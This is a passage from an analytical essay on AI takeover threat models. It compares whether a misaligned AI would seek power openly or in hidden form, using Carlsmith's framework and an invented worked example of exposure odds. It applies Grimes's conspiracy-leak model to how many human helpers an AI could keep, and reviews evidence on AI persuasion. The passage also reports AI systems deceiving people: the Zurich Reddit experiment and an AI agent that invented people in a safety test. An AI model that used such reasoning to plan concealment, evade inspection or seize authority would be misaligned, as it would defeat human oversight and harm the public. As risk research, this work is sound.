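- *People.* Napoleon and Genghis Khan won loyalty partly through personal presence, which an AI communicating by text or video may lack. If it used a front man, it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. A government could freeze its money, and if it had territory of its own, other countries could blockade it.

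The usual reply to the first two points is that AIs could think much faster than people, run many experiments at once and need fewer experiments overall. It would also be enough for an AI if just one of many possible technologies were easy to develop. Nobody yet knows how far intelligence can replace experiments, and Fodor is right that the stories tend to assume an answer.

His point about people has held up less well. AIs learn from huge amounts of human writing and from conversations with users, so we can now see how one might acquire social skills. Kulveit and colleagues mention that a growing number of people describe leading AI models as close friends, though this is far from being willing to follow one into a revolution.

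Fodor argues that takeover would be slow and difficult, but not that no AI would attempt it. If he is right, we should expect early failures, such as half-built laboratories, suspicious orders for equipment and supporters who lose interest. In the stories about a hidden AI, people see little until it is nearly too late. Slow progress on weapons would also extend the time during which popular support was useful to an AI, which supports KAP's memetic cocoon scenario, though Fodor's doubts about persuasion count against it.

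### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence without any AI plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems cannot work without people.

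If AIs do the work instead, this protection weakens. Governments need citizens in at least three ways that AI could change:

- *Taxes.* States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who in turn tend to have less influence over them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could end up in a similar position.
- *Security.* Governments rely on human police and soldiers, whose power to refuse orders automation could remove, as Forethought also warns. AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.
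- *Law.* Humans currently write, interpret and enforce the law. If AIs did much of this work, the law could become too complex for people to use without an AI's help.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, because each decision to rely on AI may be sensible for the person who makes it. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster competitors. Governments worry about falling behind other countries, and AI administrators are cheap, consistent and unlikely to take bribes.

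Attempts to protect people can create new problems. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economic problem has become a political one.

In the milder version, which they call *relative disempowerment*, life might seem to be getting better. Crime falls, public services improve, and elections continue. Politicians still pass laws, but they increasingly ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. In *absolute disempowerment*, people may be unable to meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms.

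*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. According to the paper, managing the risk depends in large part on how society adopts AI systems and whether people can still meet their economic needs, not only on the systems themselves.

### Authority that moves in plain view

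The choice between openness and concealment arises only if an AI is seeking power. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, authority can move to AIs publicly without any AI seeking it. Ministries might announce their AI contracts and publicize the savings. There would be no AI candidate for voters to reject and no secret aim for journalists to uncover. People might still miss how much authority had moved in total, because each office would know mainly about its own decisions.

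From outside, the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could look just like the middle of *AI 2027*, with ministers approving almost everything their AIs recommend. But Agent-5 in *AI 2027* slants its advice to help Agent-4, whereas every AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* might do exactly what its user asked.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people should lose influence even when their AIs come from rival companies, pass every safety test and show no sign of working together. Removing any one model would make little difference, because another would take over its work. If a hidden AI is causing the loss instead, its advice should tend to favour its own aims, and finding and removing it could help a great deal.

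Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence by, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make, the complexity of legislation, and how far democratic processes still affect outcomes. These measures would be useful warnings, but most of them would change in the same way if Agent-5 were in charge. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would also have to check whose interests the decisions served.

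Gradual disempowerment would count as a takeover, as defined here, if AIs ended up making decisions that people could not reverse, even if nobody had planned it. But people could also lose control of the economy without any AI gaining it, if competition forced every company and AI to behave in much the same way, and that would not be a takeover.

The two kinds of story could also combine. If a society were already handing decisions to AIs, a misaligned AI might gain a great deal of authority just by doing its job well. For a long time it would behave much like an aligned AI and would need neither a movement nor a conspiracy. Even if people later discovered its aims and removed it, they would still depend on the other AIs.

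### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these gradual accounts show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause major conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this kind of break in social life a "social singularity".

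His criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is partly unfair. They ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also discuss checks and balances and explain how these might backfire. But they show only that resistance would be difficult. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing policy and culture. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, although they didn't rely on the industry's product to write policy, as they might rely on AI.

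Jedlička expects more reversals, sudden changes and differences between countries than a steady loss of influence would produce. Some countries might quickly hand decisions over to AI while others ban the practice. If voters turned against AI in government generally, an AI adviser could lose its position even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. A misaligned adviser would then have to decide whether to win the public over or hide its role.

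## When openness would pay: a worked comparison

An adviser in that position would have to compare winning people over, staying hidden, and giving up on control. Carlsmith set out a framework for such comparisons in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* and later refined it. He thinks arguments about AI risk, including some of his own, often show that an AI has some reason to seek power without addressing whether its other reasons outweigh that one.

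### What the AI would weigh

The framework covers only AIs that make plans, stick to them, and care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from taking over the world if doing so would take longer than that. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that roughly meet these conditions, because a good artificial employee would need most of the same abilities. He is less sure that they will have long time horizons, since many useful tasks are short.

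Such an AI will attempt a takeover only if its best plan for one looks better than its best alternative. That depends on five things:

- *Success*: how likely the plan is to work.
- *Ambition*: how much the AI values the position it would end up in.
- *Inhibition*: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- *Failure aversion*: how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.
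- *Satisfaction*: how much it values its best alternative to takeover.

Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to live abroad under a false name. She might decide against it because she likes her job, hates lying or fears prison, or because the money would be less useful to her as a fugitive.

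An AI's choice of path affects everything on the list except satisfaction. An AI that strongly disliked deceiving people would dislike the open path less than the hidden one, at least if it was also honest about its aims. Failure might also be less bad for an AI on the open path, because people who refuse its request for more authority may still keep it running in a smaller role. They are less likely to keep an AI they have caught plotting.

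The value of what the AI wins can also differ between the two paths. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it with nuclear weapons before ruling it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's pandemic damages the world that Sable is trying to take over. An AI with millions of supporters might inherit a world in better condition, but it might have to share more of it.

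### When every route is easy

These differences hardly matter to an AI that could take over easily by almost any route. Failure is too unlikely to worry about, and if one route involves something the AI dislikes, it can probably find another. The AI would then choose takeover even if it were only slightly better than the alternative. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that is asked to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one. The example is silly, but it shows how little effort or risk Bostrom imagines takeover would involve.

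Suppose a secret takeover would succeed 99% of the time and an open one 98%. A mild dislike of lying could lead the AI to choose openness, unless a mild dislike of publicity offset it. We could hardly predict its choice, and humans would almost certainly lose control either way.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have this much power if AI improved very fast, but he does not assume it. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, some working on security against the new one, and rival projects might be close behind. If takeover is difficult, or possible only by a few routes, he thinks it is much harder to argue that an AI would attempt it because power is useful. The choice between openness and concealment matters mainly in these cases.

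### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Count a successful takeover as 1 and a failure as 0, whichever path the AI takes.

On the hidden path, the AI needs 36 months to prepare. Each month there is a 2% chance that somebody exposes it and people shut it down, so its chance of getting to attempt a takeover is 0.98^36, or about 48%. The attempt has a 60% chance of success. The hidden path's overall chance of success is therefore 0.48 × 0.6, or about 29%.

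On the open path, the AI seeks authority as an AI. Let *a* be the chance that people tolerate this. If they do, the AI has a 70% chance of eventually gaining control that they cannot take back, so the open path is worth 0.7 × *a*. This is more than 0.29 only if *a* is above 0.41.

With a shorter wait of six months, the hidden path is worth 0.98^6 × 0.6, or 0.53, and the open path is worth more only if *a* is above 0.76.

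If the period stays at 36 months but the AI survives half of all exposures, as Agent-4 survives the leak in one ending of *AI 2027*, the monthly risk of an exposure it doesn't survive falls to about 1%. The hidden path is then worth 0.42, and *a* has to be above 0.60.

Finally, give the AI a lawful bargain that it is certain to get and that it values at 0.35.

| Case | Value of hidden path | Value of bargain | Better of the two | Tolerance needed for openness to beat hiding |
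|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, every exposure fatal | 0.29 | 0.35 | Bargain | 0.41 |
| 6 months, every exposure fatal | 0.53 | 0.35 | Hiding | 0.76 |
| 36 months, half of exposures survived | 0.42 | 0.35 | Hiding | 0.60 |

In the first case, the bargain also makes openness harder to justify. The open path now has to beat 0.35 instead of 0.29, so *a* has to be above 0.50.

Much of the disagreement between the scenarios comes from these inputs. *AI 2027* assumes a short wait and forgiving institutions, so hiding looks good. KAP's memetic cocoon scenario assumes a long wait, during which people could easily find and switch off a hidden project, and a public that grows steadily more tolerant. Barnett expects the bargain to be worth a lot. Each of these conclusions is compatible with Carlsmith's framework.

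The example also shows how much waiting can lower the AI's overall chance of success. At a 2% monthly risk, an AI certain to succeed after 36 months would have an overall chance of only 0.48, compared with 0.53 if it tried after six months with a 60% chance. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if it raises the AI's chance of success when it tries by about a fiftieth of its current value, for example from 60% to a little over 61%. An AI that is improving quickly might manage this for a while.

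This comparison heavily favours the bargain by assuming that people will keep it. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs currently have no right to enforce a contract. In the first case, the AI would go back to hiding if it thought people were less than about 83% likely to keep their word. The value of 0.35 also depends on the AI's goals. An AI with modest goals might get that much value from a few data centres, while one that wanted as much space as possible might need about a third of all space.

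The open path may be better or worse than the example suggests. If an AI could keep a minor role worth 0.1 after people turned it down, openness would need a tolerance of only 0.32 in the first case. But an open AI may still be hiding its aims. If it also needed 36 months, with a 1% monthly risk that somebody discovered those aims and ended the attempt, it would need a tolerance of 0.59. This assumes that the 70% does not already include that risk. An AI could also try openness first and hide if people refused, although they would probably be watching it by then.

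### How long people keep a secret

Part of the risk of exposure comes from human helpers. The researcher David Robert Grimes built a simple model of shared secrets to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that any leak by a conspirator exposes the whole conspiracy, and ignores discovery by outsiders. If the number of conspirators stays the same, the formula is:

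L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the chance that the secret is out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The model uses this last value as the yearly rate of exposure.

Grimes estimated p, the leak rate per person per year, from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme ran for about six years before it was exposed, and he counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 as conspirators, which gives a rate of about 4 in a million. He got nearly the same rate from the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For a scandal over unsound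 forensic evidence at the FBI, he counted 500 people over six years, which gives 245 in a million.

For a three-year wait, the formula gives these chances of exposure:

| People who know | At 4 leaks in a million | At 245 leaks in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 94% |

As long as the risk is small, ten times as many helpers means about ten times the risk. At the higher rate, an AI would need about 1,100 helpers who knew its secret for leaks alone to produce the example's 2% monthly risk. At the lower rate, it would need about 68,000. If these rates are roughly right, an AI with a handful of knowing helpers is more likely to be exposed by the people who inspect it than by those helpers. The formula is less useful for very large groups, because it never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure within a year, even if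 everyone on Earth knows the secret.

### A correction and some larger problems

Three days after the paper came out, a reader found a mistake in it. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant risk in cases where the number of conspirators changed. In his graphs, the total chance that a shrinking group had been exposed rose and later fell, as if people could forget a scandal so thoroughly that it had never happened. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk over time:

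L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s) ds), where φ(s) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(s)

The integral runs from the start of the conspiracy to year t. His conclusions rested on the results for groups of constant size, which did not change. An AI would probably recruit gradually, so the corrected version is the one that applies to it. At the lower leak rate, building up steadily to 1,000 helpers over three years carries about half the risk of exposure of having all 1,000 from the start.

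The leak rates are a bigger problem than the formula. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that PRISM may have involved only hundreds or even tens of people. If 30 people had known about it, the leak rate would be about a thousand times higher, and ten helpers would have an 11% chance of exposure over three years instead of 0.01%. Grimes deliberately used large headcounts to be generous to the conspirators. That is sensible when arguing that a conspiracy of 400,000 people would fail, but it makes a small conspiracy look much safer than it may be.

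Another bias works in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, notes that nobody can count the ones that never did, which would lower the leak rate if they were included. Grimes accepts that this might be a problem but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the editor of Grimes's paper argued that three estimates were better than none, and Richard Tol replied that he thought three cases were too few to support any conclusion.

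Hagen reports an objection from the philosopher M Dentith that none of the whistleblowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden at the NSA, Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI each discovered what other people were doing. Hagen replies that they did at least work for the institutions involved. An AI could reduce the number of people who knew its secret by working without human helpers, but this wouldn't reduce the number of engineers and safety researchers at the company running it who might notice something.

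Helpers who do not know the secret cannot leak it, which helps an AI like Sable. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, argues that dividing up knowledge this way fails in science because other researchers check the results. An AI's private advice to a minister may go unchecked. Still, unwitting helpers keep messages and payment records, which investigators could later piece together.

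A conspiracy may survive a leak. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, argues that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, and that it may be enough if most people do not believe the allegations. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so outsiders could read about it long before Buxtun drew public attention to it. An AI could likewise survive if the evidence against it was public but obscure.

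### What the evidence has to supply

To replace the invented numbers, we need to know how often people would tolerate an AI that openly sought authority and asked for something important. We need to know this for the public and for the officials and companies that could shut the AI down. Surveys of whether people like chatbots are only loosely related to this question.

We also need to know how quickly people expose an AI that hides its role or aims, and what they do when they find out. In the example, an AI that faces a 2% monthly risk of exposure and survives half of its exposures has nearly the same prospects as one that faces a 1% risk and survives none. But we would see more scandals in the first case, and half of them would leave the AI in place, while every scandal in the second would lead to a shutdown.

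Carlsmith's framework assumes that the AI's estimates are reasonably accurate, but an AI might have little experience to base them on. If it badly underestimated its chance of getting caught, it might hide when openness or a bargain would have served it better. Some of the AIs caught early could therefore be ones that chose poorly, and their cases would be weaker evidence of how long a more careful AI could stay hidden.

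## How people respond to AI that openly seeks influence

Nobody has measured *a*, the chance in the worked example that people tolerate an AI that openly seeks authority. But researchers have tested whether people stop listening once they know an AI is talking to them, pollsters have asked whether AI would make better decisions than politicians, and there have been a few small political cases.

### Labelling a message as AI-written

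Some earlier research suggested that an AI would have less influence if people knew it was an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. But such ratings are a poor predictor of how much an argument changes people's minds.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured how much a message changed people's support for a policy. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and then showed them a message in favour of it written by GPT-4o. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support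 rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

The results are still compatible with an AI label making a message slightly less persuasive, by up to 1.7 points compared with no label or 2.9 points compared with a human expert label. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people had strong views about, and described the AI as an expert. They think factual messages like theirs may work regardless of who wrote them, and that a label might reduce persuasion more if the AI made personal appeals.

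Labels made no difference in live conversation either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before an EU rule took effect requiring providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Chatbots would apparently lose hardly any influence if their providers followed that rule.

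But most people learned nothing new from the notice. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues better tests whether knowing that AI is involved matters, because only 31% of the unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message.

### When people learn what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an order to hide its persuasive goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. Its members also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

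An AI that campaigned openly for a cause might lose less than this, because nobody could catch it hiding its purpose. But participants saw all the instructions at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concealment from that of the persuasive goal. A misaligned AI, though, would probably lose more if its final aims came out.

The chatbot still had some effect on people who had read its instructions. But we can't be sure that all 6.3 points came from its arguments, because there was no comparison group that went without a persuasive conversation.

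Opponents could also weaken an AI's influence by linking it to a political party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economics. Before the conversation, one group read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Without it, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who had read it.

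People who read the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more. They also became less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information about policy, so the warning affected more than the conversation itself. An AI seeking office would face attacks like this every day, from people who could choose the most effective photograph. Still, most of ChatGPT's effect remained despite the warning.

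A scandal about one AI could reduce trust in others. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to its users. These users trusted the chatbot's intentions much less than a control group did, and the gap in how the two groups rated its advice remained after both learned its real aim. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups. After such a scandal, the public might be less willing to listen to an honest AI that asked for authority.

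### AI against expert persuaders

An AI that loses a quarter or even half of its influence may still be more persuasive than most of its human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The effects below are relative to a conversation about a non-political topic.

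| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

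The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

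In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, or ask them to guess. Many probably did guess, given the long, instant replies, but the experiments do not measure how persuasive an AI would be if it were identified as one. If the results of Gallegos and colleagues carry over, the AI should keep most of its lead when people are told what it is.

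Time reduced the effect much more than any label did. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to almost nothing. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

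An AI building a movement would therefore have to keep talking to its followers, as Toddler Shoggoth does in KAP's memetic cocoon scenario. Popular chatbots could already do this, since many people use them every day. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people grow tired of being persuaded.

### Disapproval of AI campaigners

People can be persuaded by an AI and still think it shouldn't be campaigning. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to name an issue that mattered to them, then to imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to talk to them through either a human or an AI chatbot.

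People in both countries rated the AI version as less acceptable, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. It also lowered their opinion of the organisation behind the campaign and made them more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. People who saw AI as risky reacted more strongly on several of these measures. Yet on average, people were as willing to talk to the AI as to the human.

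This suggests that an AI loses more legitimacy than attention when people know it is an AI. This matters for the open path, which needs people to accept an AI's right to a political role as well as listen to its arguments. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found a fairly modest penalty, but their chatbot only worked for a human organisation. An AI campaigning for itself might face a larger penalty, because many people would object to its ambition as well as its methods.

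Humans who admit to using AI seem to face a similar reaction. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less when they disclosed using AI, because the disclosure made them seem less legitimate. A politician who openly relied on an AI might therefore lose some support, which gives him a reason to hide how much he relies on it.

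### Trust in chatbots and trust in politicians

Surveys of whether people would prefer AI to their politicians seem much more encouraging for an ambitious AI. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* from the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports the same research differently. It says 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% trusted the chatbot but not the officials. However, these two totals don't show that 58% trust the chatbot *more* than elected officials.

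The project also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, which is closer to the question of open political authority. In the fourth round, with 1,052 participants in 68 countries, nearly 38% believed it could, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project put the figure at 36.6%. Both figures are minorities, although *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, a summary by the same project, says that the global public consistently took this view. The samples include only about 15 people per country, so they are almost no use for judging opinion in any one country.

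Low trust in politicians also makes them easier for an AI to compete with. Across 33 mostly rich countries, the OECD (2026) found that 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none. People had considerably more trust in the police, courts and civil service, which would have to either carry out an AI's orders or refuse them.

General opinion of AI is mixed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of people worldwide said in 2025 that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have felt both ways. Such mixed feelings make it hard to guess from these polls what people would think of AI in government.

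*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports on a survey in Britain and Japan that comes closest to asking people how they would respond to an AI that openly sought influence. Respondents were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool, but strongly opposed letting machines make democratic decisions. An AI that advised officials would therefore probably meet less resistance than one that tried to replace them.

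### AI candidates and an AI minister

Some voters have already been able to choose candidates who promised to give an AI a role in government. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that was supposed to help shape his policies. He won 179 votes and came last. In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and received about 3% of the primary vote. Michihito Matsuda did better in 2018 in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, where he promised AI-led government. He won about 4,000 votes and finished third.

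These results are weak evidence that voters dislike AI, because little-known candidates without a major party usually do badly anyway. In each case, the human candidate would have held the office and could legally have ignored the chatbot.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella, an AI assistant on a government website, a minister without an election. He said that it would award all public contracts and promised that this would make the process completely free of corruption. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports his argument that technology has no friends and no fear of retaliation, a useful quality in what he called "a country of cousins". An AI that openly sought authority could make the same argument for itself.

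Many Albanians were unconvinced by Diella. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* describes a mixed reaction, including social media users who predicted that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania. Critics in parliament objected that it was not human. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government had used, sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed to play an assistant, not a minister. She said strangers now called her Diella and thought she was in the government. A court refused to suspend the avatar immediately but allowed her case to continue.

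A year later, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. The agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The journalist Katerina Sula (2026) had already called the whole project a smokescreen in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*. Rama was still defending it at the United Nations that month, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

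The response to Diella is therefore better evidence of how Albanians see their government than of how they see AI. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so any authority it had was legally his. At the appointment, the government gave no details of how humans would supervise it. An AI can evidently hold a minister's title without the public knowing whether it decides anything, and people may distrust it because of who built it.

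### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its sycophantic responses.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o after all, and users organised. A press release from #keep4o (2026) described a worldwide coalition of users and developers and accused the company of breaking its promises. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to build their own versions of the model. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o*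 (2026), users write about the loss as a bereavement.

The protests gained paying users about six more months with GPT-4o. OpenAI also kept the model available to software developers, but did not credit the protests for this in its announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Throughout, the company had the legal power to retire the model without anyone's permission, while users could do little more than complain, cancel their subscriptions or try to copy what they had lost.

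OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most users no longer had access to it, so the figure understates how many people might have liked it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be several hundred thousand people, and a political party would benefit from having that many equally devoted members.

This case suggests that supporters would struggle to shield an AI from shutdown. But GPT-4o was not leading a movement, and an AI with the mixed following that KAP describes might last longer. Such an AI might also frighten people who weren't threatened by a few thousand sad posts about a chatbot.

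### From approval to obedience

The evidence supports the early part of the open path. People will listen to something they know is an AI, it can change their minds, and some become attached enough to campaign for it. There is no comparable evidence that people would accept an AI's decisions as binding.

The surveys can't fill this gap, because people can agree that AI could make better decisions without giving anything up. They are probably imagining decisions they would like. A ruler also raises taxes, closes hospitals and sends people to prison, and needs the people harmed by these decisions to comply. Someone who trusts a chatbot can close it when it gives bad advice, but can't opt out of a government's decisions.

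An AI ruler would also need obedience from people who never wanted it. If 37% of the public thought it would govern better than politicians, it would still have to govern the other 63%. Its opponents would try throughout the campaign to reduce the 37%, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests they would have some success.

Approval might also grow with experience. People who would reject an AI mayor in a survey could get used to one that fixed the roads. Many people already accept automated decisions about loans or benefits, but a bank or government is responsible for those decisions, and people can appeal to a human or sue. Accepting them is closer to accepting delegated authority than to obeying an AI in its own right.

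A better test would give an AI real power over something modest, such as dividing a neighbourhood's repair budget or settling disputes between residents. Researchers could compare how often people followed its decisions with how often they followed identical decisions from a human official. The most useful results would come from people who could safely ignore a decision that went against them.

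## How long hidden influence lasts and how well it works

In the worked example, the hidden path's odds depend on two invented numbers, a 2% monthly risk of exposure and a 60% chance that the final attempt succeeds. As far as anyone knows, no misaligned AI has spent years in hiding, so we can't replace these numbers with measurements. The closest evidence comes from AIs that have deceived people, usually on somebody's instructions, and from governments that have secretly interfered in other countries' politics.

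### Four months on a debating forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them.

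The AI wrote under false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists among them a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had some comments tailored to the individual reader.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI had changed people's views three to six times as often as human commenters did. They later decided not to publish the results, so the claim never went through peer review.

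A delta is also easier to win than what a power-seeking AI would need. People come to this forum willing to change their minds, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. A delta also doesn't show whether they still held the new view later. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contests between AI and human persuaders five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect had disappeared.

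The experiment is better evidence about secrecy. Dataconomy (2025) reports that nobody in the community flagged the accounts. The moderators found out only because the researchers told them, as planned, at the end of the study. The deception lasted four months, and we don't know how much longer it could have lasted if the researchers had kept quiet. But strangers on a forum rarely check one another's identities, while a minister's staff would probably want to know who was sending the minister advice.

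The moderators called the study "psychological manipulation" and said they would have refused permission. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also called it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. They were all reacting to comments in a debating forum, written for researchers who had disclosed the experiment. People who discovered that an AI had secretly influenced a government for its own purposes would presumably be much angrier, although anger does not always lead to a shutdown, as the committee vote in *AI 2027* illustrates.

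### An agent that invented people

The Zurich researchers chose to deceive people, but in a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the British government, an AI agent deceived people without anyone asking it to.

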